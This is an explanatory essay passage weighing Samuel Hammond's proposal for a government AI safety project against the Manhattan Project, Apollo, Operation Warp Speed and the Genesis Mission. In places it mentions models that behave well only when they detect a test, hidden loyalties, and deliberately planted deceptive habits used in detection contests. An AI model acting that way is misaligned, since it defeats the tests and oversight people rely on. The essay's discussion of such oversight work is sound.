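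That lawsuit also bears on Hammond's argument to Docker that a joint venture would let the companies coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom "and not violate antitrust laws", which restrict agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the cofounder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They claim that an agreement to develop AI more slowly reduces the value of what customers pay for.

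The antitrust complaint contains only allegations, but it supports Hammond's view that companies can't safely coordinate on their own. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. They object to a private agreement, whereas Hammond wanted officials to compel cooperation.

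But he didn't name a law that would let officials do so, and without one the venture might look like the same agreement with government observers present. Amodei had written that the government could enable safety talks between companies without taking part in them. If that much smaller measure would work, the antitrust problem is a weak reason for creating a joint venture.

### What would keep the project within limits?

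Hammond told Docker that he favoured a "constrained Leviathan", a state strong enough to impose the rule of law but also bound by it. The idea comes from *The Narrow Corridor* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and "Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Hammond, once a committed libertarian, told the Center for Humane Technology that he had come to see property rights and religious freedom as partly the products of stronger states.

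AI could upset this balance in either direction, since it helps security agencies process more data and may also give individuals abilities like those of an intelligence agent. In 2023 Hammond mostly feared that the state would become too weak. He told Docker about a friend on a 30-person Federal Trade Commission team that polices competition in the entire US pharmaceutical industry. The friend was reading 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand, while the company's lawyers would soon have AI to do this. Hammond wanted the government to adopt AI quickly just to keep up.

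Speaking with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond used a thought experiment about the opposite danger. Suppose everyone woke up with glasses that could see through walls and clothes. People might get used to having no privacy, they might line their homes with shielding, or the government might confiscate the glasses and keep their use to itself. One of the hosts, Daniel Barcay, said that this last response would lead towards dystopia. It is also the response most like Hammond's red tier. Hammond expected a mixture of the three responses. He also thought that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, and that the question was how to limit it.

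The 2023 plan includes little about limits on the project. Hammond admired the original Manhattan Project because the government set its leaders a goal and gave them wide discretion over how to reach it, but a constrained Leviathan needs rules that bind its leaders. Forethought suggests requiring a central project to be open about its models' abilities and risks, and restricting its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies. It also suggests requiring a leading developer to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

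Hammond wanted training runs at least ten times as expensive as GPT-4's. If cost is a fair guide to computing power, the rule would at first make the project sell a model like GPT-4, which the companies could already match. After a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-4's, the project would have to sell a model from a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. That would spread power much more widely, but each sale would create another copy for spies to steal. Forethought also concedes that such rules are easier to reverse than competition between several projects, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

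Hammond's project has one check that a fully merged project would lack. Its staff would include people from rival companies, who would have the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in a model and a commercial motive to object. But they would need security clearances, which could prevent them from telling the public. Congress could give an independent inspector access to the secret sites and make the project's powers expire unless it voted to renew them. Congress would have to do this at the start, before the project had the most powerful AI in the world.

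When he spoke to the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond wanted stricter oversight and safety standards for AI companies and much looser rules for most other industries. He thought the organizations able to build the most dangerous systems were few enough that they should be able to coordinate, as countries have done over nuclear and chemical weapons. This approach would leave the most powerful models with several competing companies and give the government less power to abuse. The companies would still need a lawful way to agree on when to slow down.

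## Does the comparison with the atomic bomb project hold?

The historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that Americans have called for new Manhattan Projects on cancer, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. Hammond agreed that the phrase is usually overhyped. But in his Foundation for American Innovation post, he called AI a rare exception because AGI seemed close and powerful AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons unless people could be sure of controlling it.

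Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about uranium in 1939, but little happened until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. The Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, and within three years the project had built two types of working bomb. Hammond wanted the same speed and scale, and leaders with the wide discretion that General Groves had. He also argued against a pause, writing that the original project had tried to "master" atomic weapons, not to slow down their construction.

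That leaves out the Allies' efforts to slow Germany down. In 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant producing heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. Hammond's red tier would likewise hold companies back.

### Manhattan or Apollo?

Docker asked Hammond whether "Apollo Project" would be a better name, since the moon programme was more benign than one that built weapons. On The Cognitive Revolution, Hammond replied that both projects came from a time when the US government had more state capacity, with its own experts and fewer rules to follow. He said NASA couldn't reach the moon within ten years today, though SpaceX could. Still, he thought research on dangerous models was "more Manhattan Project than Apollo".

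Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model. They were responding to the 2024 call for a project to race for AGI, not to Hammond. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, a share they say would equal $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian. They worry that people would distrust AI from a secret military project, as many distrust nuclear power partly because of its link with weapons. Their alternative would pay for AI education, uses in health care, safety research and new energy supplies, and would include diplomacy with China.

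Chessen and Martell's point about trust applies to Hammond's top-secret data centres, but not to his testbeds for outside researchers. However, Apollo was also a race, and they want the United States to lead in AGI. A friendlier name also wouldn't make it safer to train a deceptive model on purpose. Hammond's Manhattan Project comparison is more candid about the danger, but it also makes other governments more likely to think of a weapon.

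### How would anyone know it had worked?

In August 2019, almost four years before the op-ed, Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* examined calls for a crash programme to develop AI. It didn't discuss a safety project, and some of the five differences it lists are less convincing now. Two of them matter more for Hammond's plan than for the plans it examined.

Most of the science came before the Manhattan Project. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission by 1942, so the main task was engineering. According to Wellerstein, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium received about 80% of the money, and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4%. The project also had a clear goal. Its engineers had to make enough of the right material and pack it together in the right way, and after the Trinity test in July 1945 everyone involved knew they had succeeded.

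Martin and Halina argued that AI had no comparable principles, and that researchers couldn't even agree on a test for general intelligence. Companies have since built far more capable models without either, largely by scaling up methods that already worked. This weakens the objection when it is applied to an AGI race project, which could spend its money on scaling those methods further. The objection is still serious for Hammond's project, because alignment has nothing like the theory of fission. The atomic bomb project is therefore a better comparison for the projects Hammond has criticised than for his own.

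The lack of a test would also make an AI safety project hard to manage. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had to judge the bomb on the advice of physicists who wanted funding for it. When engineers on a review panel refused to estimate the time or cost, the physicist Arthur Compton suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Bush later told Roosevelt $400 million, and the bomb project cost $2 billion. But experiments could at least settle whether the physicists were right about the basic science, as one did in December 1942, when a team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

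The head of Hammond's project would have no such experiment to rely on. If two teams disagreed about whether a model was honest, good test results wouldn't settle it, because the model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Waiting for a test like Trinity would be reckless, because a superintelligence that failed it might be impossible to stop. The bomb's designers had a similar worry, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes Compton's recollection that if the risk had been real, "these bombs must never be made". Physicists could calculate that it wasn't, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

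Hammond could reply that the project should have smaller goals. For example, one team could hide a deceptive habit in a model and see whether another team can find it. Success would be easy to recognise, and the DARPA-style competitions he suggested would suit this work. But a programme of such contests would look much less like the Manhattan Project, and success in them wouldn't show that the same methods work on a superintelligence.

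### Could the government still run one?

Martin and Halina also see a difference in the people available. Many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war then put almost everyone with the relevant skills to work on one goal. AI researchers work for competing companies, and many would hate working under military secrecy in a remote laboratory. The researchers are at least concentrated in a few places. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye observes that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

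Martin and Halina also doubted that a government would spend on this scale in peacetime. Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in 1993, when its cost had reached $12 billion. Private companies have since made spending of this size common in AI, but they own what they pay for. The wartime government controlled the patents even though firms such as DuPont and Chrysler did some of the work. Zhang Zhipeng's South China Morning Post article, *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, describes the government as going from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

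Zhang Zhipeng was writing about a later programme, the Genesis Mission. Under Hammond's plan, the government would own the data centres instead of renting them and could compel companies to use them, but it would still depend on those companies for people who know how to train a frontier model.

Hammond's remarks on state capacity make the comparison harder to defend. If the US government can no longer run projects like those of the 1940s and 1960s, a plan that relies on its doing so is risky. He seems to think that wide discretion would restore some of the lost ability. That might help with hiring and buying equipment, where federal rules are slow. But Groves had wartime support and a president who could pay for the early work without asking Congress. Hammond's SpaceX example also suggests a different method. If a company under contract can do what NASA can't, the government might learn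 more about AI safety by paying outside groups for results than by running its own laboratory.

### Secrecy and momentum

Officials hid the bomb project from Congress. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", according to Wellerstein, and members who asked questions were scolded. Eventually officials told a few politicians about the project so that they could approve more money and keep their colleagues quiet. Meanwhile, the cost grew to five times Bush's estimate.

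The Manhattan Project's secrecy didn't keep out Soviet spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after Trinity. It needed much of that time to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only the computers to run it, so a leak would end the American lead much sooner. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* concludes that an AI Manhattan Project would probably need tighter security than most of the sealed facilities where officials now handle highly classified material have. Hammond expected the Defense Department to improve on the companies' security, but it would also have to do much better than Los Alamos did.

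The wartime project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Its founders feared a German bomb and wanted their own as a deterrent. Even after it became clear that Germany had never made a full attempt, work continued, and Japan became the target. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned on ethical grounds. Common Dreams uses this history to argue against an Energy Department post that called for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race. Momentum only partly explains why the work continued, since the United States was still at war with Japan. But by the summer of 1944 about 125,000 people worked on the bomb, most without knowing the purpose of their work, and fewer than a dozen had a say in how to use the bomb.

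The last difference Martin and Halina list is that fear of the Nazis gave the bomb project an urgency that AI lacked. Hammond would reject that difference, since by 2023 he thought AI more dangerous than the bomb. Wellerstein conceded that a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb could justify another such project. Even so, Hammond's project could easily continue after it had served its purpose. Other agencies would want to use its largest model if it turned out to be easy to control, and the staff could always propose one more experiment if it turned out to be dangerous. Hammond didn't say which result would be bad enough to end the project, or who would decide. An obvious precaution would be to settle both before the first training run.

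### What became of international control?

Martin and Halina do see one similarity. Success with AI means both building it and managing it well, and by that standard the Manhattan Project is a poor model. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon of war. They foresaw an arms race and the difficulty of international control, but officials used the bomb anyway. This should worry Hammond, who wanted independent safety groups to shape his project's research, because the Chicago scientists' influence over research gave them no say in what the government did with the result.

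Hammond drew a more hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project, which he used to defend starting with a domestic system. He noted that the project led to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, and that the idea for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went back to that report. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and Sam Altman's proposed agency for AI would copy it.

He is right about the connection. J. Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape the report, and Groves and Bush sat on the committee that commissioned it. The report concluded that inspectors alone could not stop governments from cheating. It proposed that an international authority own uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, and leave safer work to countries and companies. This division is a little like Hammond's red and green tiers, except that he would put the dangerous work under one national government.

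The plan failed, however. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his version, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December, and it never took effect. The IAEA opened only in 1957, when both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. It had the power to inspect but not the ownership described as essential in the report.

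The history supports Hammond's account of where the idea came from but not his order of events. In 1946 the United States already had the weapon, and it offered to share control on terms that preserved its lead for the time being. A government that had built the world's most powerful AI in secret would make much the same offer. Stalin might have refused any deal that denied him a bomb, so talks before 1945 might have failed too. But Wellerstein notes that American officials gave little thought to the postwar world and wrongly expected their monopoly to last. Hammond's project would have a better chance if negotiations began before its first large training run.

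### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's press release for the launch, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), says that the Apollo programme inspired the mission, so the two names seem to be interchangeable as publicity for a large government project.

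The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department is building a shared platform that gives researchers access to its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The 18 challenges listed there include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, autonomous laboratories and the design of nuclear weapon components, but none is about making AI itself safe. By October the portfolio had 297 projects, the newest of them meant to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

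Genesis therefore differs from Hammond's project in purpose, and also in method, because it offers researchers resources and doesn't force companies to move their largest training runs. It isn't quite an AGI race project either, because it is mainly meant to produce scientific discoveries, although Trump's order presents it as part of a race for AI dominance. Hammond asked for several billion dollars and thought the Energy Department could oversee the work. The department has now organised an AI programme of about that size in a year, which suggests that the government has more capacity than he feared, at least for handing out money and computing time. Nobody has yet tested whether the government could compel the leading AI companies to do anything.

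Genesis also lacks the single goal that made the bomb project manageable. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to simplify its aims and choose challenges with measurable outcomes. The original order also set no budget for Genesis, and Clare Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that its head, Darío Gil, has had to deny diverting other research funds to it.

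### Vaccines, genomes and power lines

Laye's preferred model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines in about a year. For AI, he wants the government to set benchmarks, pay for some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies, while the companies keep building the models. His goal is an AI that can do ten years of AI research in one, so he is proposing a faster route to AGI. The same arrangement could support safety research, and it would need much less of the state capacity that Hammond says is missing. But vaccine makers had to pass clinical trials that regulators knew how to interpret, whereas a government that promised to buy a proven alignment method would first have to decide what counts as proof.

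Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a comparison. In that project, government laboratories, universities and companies worked together for years. Its immediate practical results were modest, but it gave biologists new tools and methods. Hammond wanted much the same from his interpretability testbeds, which wouldn't need a leader like General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

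Martin and Halina compare AI to the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece while people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison is awkward for Hammond because he wanted his project to stand outside the usual regulatory process. It fits the everyday products in his green tier better than a model that might escape. For the experiments in his red tier, the Manhattan Project is still the closest of these comparisons.
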